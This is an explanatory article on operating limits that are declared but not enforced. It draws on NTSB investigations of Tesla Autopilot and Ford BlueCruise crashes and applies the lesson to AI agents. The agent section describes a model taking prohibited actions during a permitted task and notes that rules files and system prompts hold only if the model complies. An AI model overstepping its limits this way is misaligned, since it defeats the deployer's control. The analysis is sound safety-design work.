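# Operating limits that are declared but not enforced: the Tesla Autopilot record and what it means for AI agents

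## What an operating domain is, and how a limit can be declared without being enforced

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance features that steer a car and control its speed while a human driver watches the road. In the owner's manual for the 2016 Model S, Tesla told drivers to use the steering feature, Autosteer, only on highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps). The software did not enforce this limit. With the cruise control running, Autosteer would switch on wherever the car could detect lane markings, including on many roads with crossroads and private driveways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, lists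 among the contributing causes a design that let the driver use Autopilot in ways Tesla's guidance ruled out. Companies that build or use AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, also write down limits that their software may or may not enforce.

### Operating domains

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. Car engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD. The NTSB's examples of these conditions are road type, geographic location, clear lane markings, weather, speed range and lighting. A domain can be loose or very tight. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for driving automation, gives the examples of a cruise control for freeways in fair weather and a vehicle that stays on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. SAE International also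 holds that a feature has one domain, however many variables go into it, and works as designed only when every variable is within bounds.

An operating domain can involve many variables, as Tesla's published conditions show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, its 2020 report on a later Florida crash, lists them: limited-access highways, no cross traffic, clear lane markings, no city streets, no winding roads with sharp curves, and no bad weather with poor visibility. A freeway in thick fog is outside that domain, just as a city street is. According to the NTSB, the software would run on any road with adequate lane markings, even if the other conditions were not met.

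A maker usually draws the boundary around something the system cannot do. Autopilot could not reliably detect vehicles crossing its path. Limited-access roads have no crossing traffic, so the condition on road type made up for the missing ability. (SAE International notes that business considerations can set a boundary too.)

### Why the domain is disputable at Level 2

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver watches the road throughout and must step in whenever the system misses something. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving inside its domain, and the human only has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a human to take over inside its domain. A Level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive anywhere a human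 could.

At Levels 3 and 4, the system permits its own use only inside its operating domain. At Level 2, it is less clear who enforces the limit. SAE International describes Level 2 driving as specific to a limited domain, but leaves the driver to decide when it is appropriate to switch the system on. A note in SAE's document contrasts Levels 1 and 2 with Levels 3 and 4, where every feature enforces its domain. The international standard for specifying operating domains, *Road Vehicles*, also applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

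Tesla relied on this division of labour during the NTSB's investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. It told the NTSB that domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver determines the acceptable environment. It added that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

This is about half right as a reading of the SAE scheme. A Level 2 feature does have a domain, but nothing in the scheme obliges the maker to enforce it. SAE International calls its levels descriptive rather than normative, so the scheme is a poor place to look for such an obligation. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) warns that a Level 2 vehicle that meets only the minimum requirements of J3016 is unlikely to be safe. The NTSB argued that Level 2 systems should also run only inside the domains their makers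 set, because they have more limitations than higher-level systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had already told regulators that driving automation should "self-enforce" its domain rather than rely on users to do so.

The underlying disagreement is about whether drivers will keep watching the road. The boundary matters much less if they watch every second, because they will brake for a crossing truck that the car fails to detect. When their attention lapses, most of the remaining protection comes from the absence of crossing trucks. The vehicle-safety writer Phil Koopman says in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the safety of Level 2 depends entirely on the human supervisor's ability to intervene effectively, and adds that this is easier said than done.

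### Declared and enforced limits

In its 2017 report, the NTSB split Tesla's constraints on Autopilot into two kinds. Soft constraints were cautions to the driver, on the instrument screen or in the manual. The system imposed hard constraints automatically. More plainly, these are declared limits and enforced limits. A declared limit is stated in a manual, terms of use, documentation or a prompt, and it holds only if the reader obeys it. An enforced limit is one the system imposes whatever the user (or, in an AI agent, the model) chooses.

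Autopilot enforced some limits and only declared others. It would not start unless the driver's seat belt was latched, but the limit on road type was only stated in the manual, in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions. Spotlight PA (2026), reporting on more recent crashes of Ford cars, relayed the concern that many people never read such manuals from cover to cover. Even a careful reader would have had trouble, because one page restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" and the next restricted it to freeways and highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. A four-lane highway with intersections arguably fits the first description but clearly not the second.

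There are several steps between a sentence in a manual and a physical impossibility:

1. The maker writes the limit down, as Tesla did for road type.
2. The system shows a warning when the limit becomes relevant. If Autopilot could not detect the speed limit, the instrument panel displayed "Driving on a Restricted Road."
3. The system monitors the user and issues alerts. Autopilot sensed the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, then displayed a final message, and after that it brought the car to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.
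4. The system makes the limit harder to breach. On those "restricted" roads the cruise control held the car to 45 mph. The driver could press the accelerator to go faster, but the car slowed to 45 again on release.
5. The system makes the limit impossible to breach, at least through its normal controls. Ford's hands-free driving mode runs only on certain mapped highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) credits this arrangement with not relying on drivers' compliance.

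The same function can often be built at several of these strengths. The NTSB describes a passive form of speed assistance that only alerts a speeding driver, and active forms that make the accelerator pedal harder to press or cap the speed.

Each step applies to a particular bound. Autopilot's steering-wheel alerts pressed the driver to pay attention, or at least to keep hands on the wheel. In the software on the Williston car, their timing did not depend on the type of road. The system therefore monitored the driver fairly elaborately but did not enforce the declared limit on road type. Tesla later made the timing of the alerts depend partly on the class of road, which strengthened that limit a little, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Similarly, Ford's hands-free mode works only on its mapped highways, while a second mode, which requires hands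 on the wheel, has no restriction on road type.

A limit can also be enforced but drawn in the wrong place. Tesla's software already classified roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred" and held Autopilot to lower speeds on non-preferred roads, so the car had the data for a limit based on road type. But the preferred class included a divided highway with intersections and driveways. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to preferred roads in 2016, it would still have run on the stretch of highway where the Williston driver died.

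### The gap between the declared domain and the real one

Let $D$ be the declared domain and $E$ the set of conditions in which the system will actually run. The gap is $E \setminus D$, the conditions in $E$ but not in $D$. For Autopilot in 2016, $D$ was roughly ramp-access highways in decent weather and $E$ was roughly any road with lane markings, so the gap included ordinary highways and marked city streets. If the maker fully enforces the declared domain, $E$ lies inside $D$ and the gap is empty. There may also be conditions in $D$ but not in $E$, where the system will not run even though its maker designed it for them. This makes the system less useful but does not breach the declared limit.

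Suppose a share $g$ of all use, counted in miles or in tasks, falls in the gap. Write $h_D$ for the rate of harm per mile inside the declared domain and $h_G$ for the rate in the gap. Expected harm per mile is then

$$H = (1-g)\,h_D + g\,h_G = h_D + g\,(h_G - h_D).$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is one crash per million miles inside the domain and five per million in the gap, and 10% of all miles are driven in the gap. The overall rate is then 1.4 crashes per million miles, and that 10% of miles accounts for about 36% of the crashes.

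A written limit on where to use a system works mainly by lowering $g$, and only to the extent that people follow it. Enforcing the limit sets $g$ to zero, provided the system correctly detects whether it is inside $D$. The dispute over Level 2 can be read as a disagreement about $h_G$. Tesla in effect argues that $h_G$ is acceptably low when the driver is attentive. The NTSB in effect replies that drivers are not attentive enough for that, so $h_G$ is high on real roads.

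The formula ignores the fact that people still need to make the trips that enforcement removes from the gap. If they drive those miles by hand, at a rate of harm $h_M$, enforcement saves $g\,(h_G - h_M)$ per mile of original use. If driving by hand on those roads were more dangerous than driving with Autopilot, that figure would be negative and enforcement would do harm. Crash investigations alone cannot show which is more dangerous, because they count the crashes in the gap but not the miles driven there. The NTSB listed exposure data for automated vehicles among the safety issues in its 2017 investigation.

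### Where an AI agent's limits are written

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell (a computer's command line) or a payments system. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus as examples, and say agents do things such as running commands, changing code and browsing the web for a user. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent into use and decides what it can access.

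An agent's limits can stand in at least six places, often in several at once.

| Place | Whom or what it addresses | Does it ask or prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use (the provider's contract) | User or deployer | Asks; the provider may close an account afterwards |
| Product documentation | User or deployer | Asks |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's own) | Model | Asks; the model may refuse a task that breaks them |
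| Rules file (plain-language instructions kept with a project) | Model, and the people who maintain the file | Asks, in the same way |
| Configuration (permitted folders, network addresses, actions that need approval) | Software around the model | Prevents, if that software checks each action |
| Access rights (accounts, credentials, a sealed-off environment) | Operating system or outside service | Prevents; the action fails |

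Wang and colleagues sharply criticize rules files because enforcement depends on the model's own compliance. In their view, this is no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. They contrast these files with a rule that permits reading only inside one project folder. Ordinary software can check every file access against that rule without interpretation.

How the configuration row applies depends on the product, because a setting prevents something only if software outside the model checks it. If the product only copies the setting into the model's prompt, the setting has no more force than a rules file. Other settings trigger a permission prompt, a request that a human approve an agent's action before it runs. The permission prompt does stop the agent, but how well it protects depends on how carefully the human reads it. Wang and colleagues point out that clicking "always allow"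 silently widens what the agent may do from then on.

Written limits on agents also differ from those on cars in who reads them. Tesla wrote its manual for the driver, and the car's software did not use it. A limit on an agent may be written for the user, the model or both, and either can break it. A user can give the agent work that the provider has ruled out, much as a driver can switch on Autopilot on the wrong road. The model can also take a prohibited action during a permitted task, without the user asking for it or necessarily noticing. Terms of use that only the user sees do nothing to prevent this. A system prompt helps against prohibited requests only when the model declines them.

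The declared domain is also harder to specify for an agent than for a car, whose road type can be looked up on a map. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals arise during the work, and that many of the decisions depend on meaning. Their example is an instruction to delete all the temporary files in a project folder, which is safe or not depending on how that project uses them. A list of forbidden commands cannot capture that difference. For such limits, a deployer can rely on a written instruction or a human's approval, or shrink $E$ to exclude the whole class of action, including the cases that would have been safe.

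## Crash investigations of Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2020

The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019 while a Tesla was running on Autopilot. Two were on highways with crossing traffic, which Tesla's published conditions ruled out, and two were on freeways, which the conditions allowed. A software limit on road type would have kept Autosteer off before both highway crashes, but not before the freeway crashes.

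### How the NTSB investigates a crash

NTSB investigators reconstruct a crash from the wreckage, the road, vehicle data, phone records, toxicology tests and interviews. The board's members then adopt a report that gives a probable cause, any contributing factors, and recommendations to those who could prevent similar crashes. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board grades responses to its recommendations with labels such as "Open—Acceptable Response" and "Open—Unacceptable Response".

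Much of the evidence on Autopilot came through Tesla. After the Williston crash, no commercial tool could read the car's stored data, so Tesla downloaded and interpreted 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. Its figures for the driver's hand contact with the wheel and for the car's alerts therefore depend on Tesla's logs.

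The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers the Mountain View crash and also reviews the other three.

| Crash | Road | Impact speed | Outcome | Road type inside Tesla's declared domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 7 May 2016 | US-27A, a divided highway with intersections and driveways | 74 mph | Tesla driver died | No |
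| Culver City, California, 22 January 2018 | Interstate 405 | 31 mph | No reported injury to the Tesla driver | Yes |
| Mountain View, California, 23 March 2018 | US-101, a divided highway with exit ramps | 71 mph | Tesla driver died | Yes, but with faded lane markings |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 1 March 2019 | US-441, a divided highway with side roads and driveways | 69 mph | Tesla driver died | No |

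### Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was heading east on US-27A at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the semitrailer and passed underneath it, losing its roof, and the car's 40-year-old driver died. The weather was clear and the road dry. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. Neither the Tesla driver nor the car braked. The driver's last input was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

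Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six of these warnings escalated to the first chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. The car also detected his hands on seven separate occasions, which suggests that he touched the wheel when prompted and hardly ever otherwise. Above 45 mph, the first message could take one to five minutes to appear, and the longest stretch between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes.

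So the driver more or less complied with the alerts and still failed to react to a truck across the road. The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel torque is a poor proxy for attention, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. Tesla also told the NTSB that the system sometimes fails to register a driver's light touch on the wheel. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also sold models that relied on torque, while Cadillac's 2018 CT6 used an infrared camera to track the driver's head.

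The driver took State Road 24 and then US-27A. Neither is a limited-access road, so all 37 minutes of Autopilot use fell outside the domain in Tesla's manual. The car had the means to detect this. According to the NTSB, Autopilot used satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to work out the type of road and its speed limit.

Tesla used that information to cap speed. On State Road 24, a "non-preferred" road because it has no centre divider, the software limited Autopilot to 65 mph, 5 mph over the posted limit. On US-27A, which has a median and so counted as "preferred", it would have allowed 90 mph, 25 mph over the posted limit. A September 2016 software update also tied the alerts to road class. On a preferred road above 45 mph, the first alert then came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle and after two minutes if it was not. The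 software still did not use road class to determine whether Autopilot would switch on.

To match the manual, a restriction would have had to depend on whether traffic could cross or join from the side. Road engineers already record this. Florida classifies this stretch of US-27A as a "principal arterial other", a category separate from interstates and other freeways. The NTSB said the automation systems of the time could determine whether a route was appropriate to their design domain.

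A restriction on Autosteer would have improved the driver's chances, but by how much cannot be calculated from the investigation. Without Autosteer he would have had to steer, perhaps with the cruise control still on. A car with nobody steering drifts out of its lane within seconds, so he could hardly have gone minutes without attending to the road. But the truck would still have pulled out in front of him. In the five years before the investigation, the ten miles of highway around the intersection had 84 crashes, four of them fatal, and Autopilot can have played little part in most of them.

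A stricter rule on attention might have helped too. The September 2016 update locked drivers out of Autosteer for an hour, or until they restarted the car, after three warnings. Under that rule, if the driver had behaved the same way, with six chimes in 41 minutes, he would have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance. Its only conclusion about the manual was that the driver either did not know of the guidance or did not heed it. Fortune (2017) quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "system safeguards were lacking". Tesla replied that Autopilot significantly increases safety.

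Christopher Hart, another board member, added a statement that Sumwalt joined. Hart argued that very few owners read the manual, that those who do may forget it or ignore it, and that drivers impressed by a car may experiment to see how far its abilities stretch. A clearer manual would deal with only some of this. Hart's conclusion was that the system should work only in the circumstances it was designed for, with the decision taken out of the driver's hands. (Hart was also uneasy about a car that responds to an inattentive driver by stopping in a live traffic lane, since other vehicles may then run into it.)

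### Delray Beach

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was heading south on US-441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck came out of a farm's private driveway, slowing but not stopping at the stop sign, and started to cross the highway. The Tesla went under the semitrailer and lost its roof, as at Williston, and its 50-year-old driver died. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways and 17 gaps in the median along the surrounding five miles. Security staff at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day. The road was clearly outside Autopilot's declared domain of limited-access highways with no cross traffic.

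The timing makes the case useful for comparing enforced limits with alerts. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before. The car detected no torque on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

By then Tesla had shortened its alerts again and made the delay fall in a straight line as speed rose, from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. For a speed $v$ in mph, the delay in seconds is

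$$t(v) = 60 - \frac{50}{65}\,(v - 25).$$

At 69 mph this gives 26 seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of about 25. An alert 25 seconds after the last detected torque would have appeared about 17 seconds after the crash. Even if the driver had taken his hands off the wheel the moment Autosteer came on, the alert would have appeared 15 seconds after the crash.

Tesla's shortest warning delay, 10 seconds at 90 mph, would also have been too long, because Autosteer was on for less than 10 seconds. A United Nations regulation that applies in Europe allows up to 15 seconds before a visual warning, which is also too slow. An alert after two seconds without torque would have appeared 5.7 seconds before the impact, while an alert after seven seconds would have left the driver 0.7 seconds to react. A two-second delay is plausible, since a study by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration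 (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, found that drivers were more attentive with prompts after two seconds of disengagement than with prompts after seven.

A restriction on road type can take effect without evidence of inattention. It would have stopped the driver from switching on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and he would have kept steering by hand.

A driver steering by hand at 14 mph over the limit might also have hit the truck. It was still dark, there was no street lighting, and the truck began to cross less than about four seconds before the impact, after a car in the other southbound lane had passed in front of it. The NTSB, however, believed an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

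The board also worded its probable cause more sharply than it had for the Williston crash. It listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for as a separate contributing factor, and added NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers build in such limits.

### Culver City and Mountain View

The Culver City crash happened in a carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck attending an earlier collision was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved over to go around it. The Tesla, which no longer had a vehicle to follow, accelerated and struck the fire truck at 31 mph. The Tesla's collision warning sounded about half a second before the impact.

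Every interstate is a limited-access road, so the road type was within Tesla's declared domain, and restricting Autopilot to that domain would have left it available. The NTSB's summary of the probable cause includes use of the system "in ways inconsistent with guidance and warnings from the manufacturer". This must refer to the instructions on paying attention, because the driver was on the kind of road that the manual recommended.

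The Mountain View crash is less clear-cut. On 23 March 2018, a Model X was following another car along US-101 towards a carpool exit on the left. Between the exit lane and the main lanes is a paved triangle that traffic is not meant to enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end. Just under six seconds before the crash, Autosteer steered left into the triangle. Two seconds later, the system no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph. The driver, who was most likely distracted by a game on his phone, did not brake or steer, and the Tesla hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph. The barrier's crash cushion, a device that crumples to slow a car down, was still flattened from a collision 11 days earlier. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if California's agencies had repaired the cushion in time.

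US-101 is a divided highway here, with traffic joining and leaving by ramps, so a limit on road type would have made no difference in this crash either. Tesla's condition on lane markings is relevant, however. Before first enabling Autosteer, owners had to accept an on-screen notice that told them not to use it where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The line on the right-hand edge of the triangle was worn and faded. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost track of the lane briefly or picked out a stronger line on the triangle's left side.

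On that reading, the car had left its declared domain on a road of the approved type. This limit would be much harder to enforce than one on road type. A map can show that a highway has driveways even when the camera is performing badly, but to enforce a limit on faded markings, the system has to detect when it can't read them. At Mountain View it misread the markings and gave no indication of uncertainty. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate hands-on alert for unusual lane lines, and for cases where the system finds no valid lane and has no vehicle to follow. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the crash.

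In both California crashes, better driver monitoring would have helped more than a limit on where Autopilot could be used. At Mountain View, the software allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first alert. The car gave two visual alerts and one chime earlier in the trip. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although the driver's hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

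### The three recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to the six manufacturers it listed as selling Level 2 systems, and a related one to NHTSA. To support recommendation H-17-41, it quoted a call for self-enforced domains that David Kidd had made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at a public meeting in November 2016.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Response | Last grade in the crash reports |
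|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41: build in safeguards that limit use to the conditions the system was designed for | BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen, Volvo | Described the steps they were taking | Open, acceptable (January 2020) |
| H-17-41 | Tesla | No official response | Open, unacceptable (February 2020) |
| H-17-42: sense the driver's engagement more effectively, and alert the driver when it is lacking | BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen, Volvo | Described actions planned or under way | Open, acceptable (January 2020) |
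| H-17-42 | Tesla | No official response, though it sent the NTSB a diagram of its revised alert timing | Open, unacceptable (February 2020) |
| H-17-38: develop a method to verify that manufacturers build in the safeguards of H-17-41 | NHTSA | Declined | Open, unacceptable (since August 2018) |

An "acceptable" grade means the NTSB was satisfied with what a manufacturer said it was doing, and "open" means the work was unfinished. So the table doesn't show that the other five companies prevented their driver-assistance systems from running outside their domains in 2020.

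Tesla still had not responded to the recommendations in October 2021, when the board's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. She was "deeply concerned" that Tesla had not acted four years after the recommendations, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021). Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that she also thought Tesla had undercut its statements about putting safety first by releasing more automation software to customers. Tesla had adjusted the steering-wheel sensors, according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla Criticized for Not Responding to Accident Investigators*. That change and the repeated shortening of the alerts bear on H-17-42, but neither restricted where Autopilot would run.

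The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an undated web page, marks several recommendations as closed, but not H-17-42 or H-17-38. The status of H-17-41 is less certain. The page lists it with H-17-43, a companion recommendation to two trade associations, and follows the pair with a note that "this recommendation was closed on 9/15/2024". The note is singular and comes directly after H-17-43, so it probably refers only to H-17-43, which would leave H-17-41 open too. In an April 2026 letter to the Secretary of Transportation about two fatal crashes of Fords running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, the NTSB (2026) again listed insufficient federal oversight of partial automation among the safety issues. In its press release on those crashes, the NTSB called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards.

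### Tesla's argument and the NTSB's reply

Tesla never formally answered the recommendation, but it told investigators why it did not enforce the operating domain. It said that at Level 2 the driver chooses the road, and that Autopilot is safe on that road as long as the driver stays attentive. When investigators asked whether it planned any restrictions, Tesla said the driver was solely responsible for choosing when to use the system.

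The NTSB answered that SAE International's scheme treats the operating domain of a Level 2 system as limited, and that existing cars could already detect whether a road was suitable. It objected mainly to the proviso about attention, because Tesla was relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know enough to choose the right roads. The board said that because misuse was foreseeable, Tesla had built "a system designed to fail". It cited research on human vigilance that supports its doubts about drivers' attention.

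The four crashes cast doubt on whether drivers pay attention as Tesla's claim requires, but they don't refute the claim as worded. The NTSB blamed inattention in all four, and the 10.4 seconds of visibility at Williston suggest that an attentive driver could have avoided the truck.

The Mountain View driver is the most telling example, because he knew from experience where Autopilot failed and still was not watching the road there. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again that morning, at the same interchange. The NTSB found two earlier trips in his car's logs, on 27 February and 19 March, on which Autosteer steered left at what appeared to be the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds, as Tesla said a supervising driver should. On 23 March, the day he died, he did not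 correct it. His phone's logs show the game in use during his drive to work every day that week.

If Autopilot had worked only on freeways, inattentive drivers using it would not have had to deal with trucks crossing from driveways, a hazard that Autopilot could not reliably detect and that was present in two of the three fatal crashes. Tesla might have objected that these drivers could still run into fire trucks and barriers on freeways. That is partly right, and it is why H-17-41 would not have been enough without H-17-42.

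### Why NHTSA would not verify the limits

NHTSA initially answered H-17-38 by saying that it had no plans for a verification method and would act if it found a trend of safety defects. The NTSB called this "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur, and said that the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted after Williston. It also cited NHTSA's own enforcement guidance, under which a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to account for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver has to retake control. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot after Williston and found no defect. According to the NTSB, NHTSA described Autopilot's domain in that investigation but never analysed the risk of drivers continuing to use it elsewhere.

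NHTSA (2020) set out a fuller case in a letter that June. It called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical, and unlikely to result in changes in available technologies", and gave these reasons:

- A domain has many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, lighting and traffic, and a Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver to manage them.
- Systems on the market differ widely in what they do and how they safeguard it, and manufacturers can change them with over-the-air updates after sale.
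- US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. A single standard that fitted every system would be extraordinarily difficult to write, if not impossible.
- Some safeguards get in the way of testing others. If a system runs only on mapped public roads, testers cannot switch it on at a closed track to see how it handles the remaining conditions.

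NHTSA asked the board to close the recommendation as "reconsidered". It made the same request about a newer recommendation to evaluate Autopilot for defects, saying that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted. (It later opened one, which led to Tesla's 2023 recall.)

These objections are strong against a test of every condition, since there is no easy way to certify that the system will not run when fog is too thick. They are much weaker against a check on road type, the condition at issue in both Florida crashes. An inspector could take a production car to a highway with driveways and try to switch the system on. H-17-38 also asked for a method of verification, which need not be a binding federal standard, but much of the letter discusses how hard it is to write such a standard.

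Tesla's alert timing in Europe also casts doubt on the claim that verification would be unlikely to change the technology. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there were designed to meet the United Nations rule, which requires a warning after at most 15 seconds. At the speed of the Delray Beach car, the American schedule allowed about 25 seconds. So Tesla built stricter safeguards where a regulator required them, at least for alerts.

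### The missing rates

Two of the four crashes happened outside the declared domain. It is tempting to conclude that such use is especially dangerous, but that depends on how much of it there was. Let $c$ be the share of Autopilot crashes that happen outside the domain. With $g$ again standing for the share of miles driven there, the crash rate outside the domain, relative to the rate inside it, is

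$$\frac{h_G}{h_D} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{g/(1-g)}.$$

In these four cases, $c$ is one half. If drivers covered 10% of their Autopilot miles outside the domain, the crash rate per mile was nine times as high outside it as inside. If they covered half their miles outside, the two rates were equal. If they covered 80% outside, the rate outside was a quarter of the rate inside. The crash reports are consistent with all three possibilities because none of them contains an estimate of $g$.

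One half is also not a reliable value for $c$, because it is based on only four crashes. The NTSB chose these crashes for investigation rather than sampling them from all Autopilot crashes.

In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA, in recommendation H-17-40, to define a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with automation switched on. By February 2020 the board had downgraded its rating of NHTSA's response from acceptable to unacceptable. In its letter that June, NHTSA answered this recommendation together with two others on crash data, describing its work on data recorders but not mentioning miles driven.

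Uneventful use is even harder to see, and investigators found traces of it in these cases only by chance. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for about half an hour on State Road 24, outside the domain the whole way, before he turned onto the highway where he died. At Mountain View, the NTSB found the two earlier swerves because it reviewed 15 days of the driver's logs, and it covered only the hour each morning when he drove to work. It did not know how many other Teslas had passed the same interchange on Autopilot, or how many of their drivers had to steer back into the lane.

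## Ford BlueCruise: crashes of a system whose roads are restricted by software

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode that software restricts to certain roads. The NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in this kind of restriction in recommendation H-17-41, which Ford did not receive because it sold no Level 2 cars at the time. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles on roads where the mode was allowed, and three people died. The NTSB's March 2026 report on these crashes is therefore evidence of what can still go wrong when software enforces the limit on road type.

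### How the road restriction works

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. It has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. To start either one, the driver must look at the road and apply some force to the steering wheel, and the car must be centred in a lane with visible markings on both sides.

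Hands-free mode also requires a "Blue Zone" road. Ford gives this status to certain limited-access highways that it has mapped in detail and that have gentle enough curves and lanes neither too narrow nor too wide. The car checks its satellite position against the map and makes hands-free mode unavailable outside these roads, a technique known as geofencing. The NTSB praised the design because the restriction applies whether or not the driver has read the manual.

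BlueCruise's hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past that, the car switches to hands-required mode, which works at up to 113 mph and on most roads with suitable lane markings. The map therefore restricts where drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but not where the car will steer itself. Hands-required mode is the closest counterpart to Autopilot, which also expected drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In 2024, Ford's mode was about as permissive about road type as Autopilot had been in 2016. A Mach-E driver could probably have used it on both of the Florida highways where Tesla drivers hit crossing trucks. The NTSB noted that hands-required mode could run in unsuitable conditions, though that mode played no part in the 2024 crashes.

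### The crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB never established why, though the Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably almost four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The road was straight and lit, and at the Ford's speed the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had swerved around the Honda seconds before the crash. The Ford driver, who was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, did not brake or steer away. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver.

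Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The speed limit there was 45 mph, down from the usual 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

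The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and thought she was probably using her phone. Given the shape of the road, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds before reaching it at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because another car ahead of her swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash.

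Both crashes happened on Blue Zone roads, so the geofence was working as Ford intended.

### Why the cars did not brake

The cruise control did not slow either car. Ford had programmed it to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The threshold is 65 mph according to the NTSB and 62 mph according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a summary of its defect investigation. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph.

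Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that applies the brakes when a driver fails to respond to a hazard, was on in both cars. It acts only if its combined camera and radar data reach a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the car registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stopped car approached at highway speed in the dark.

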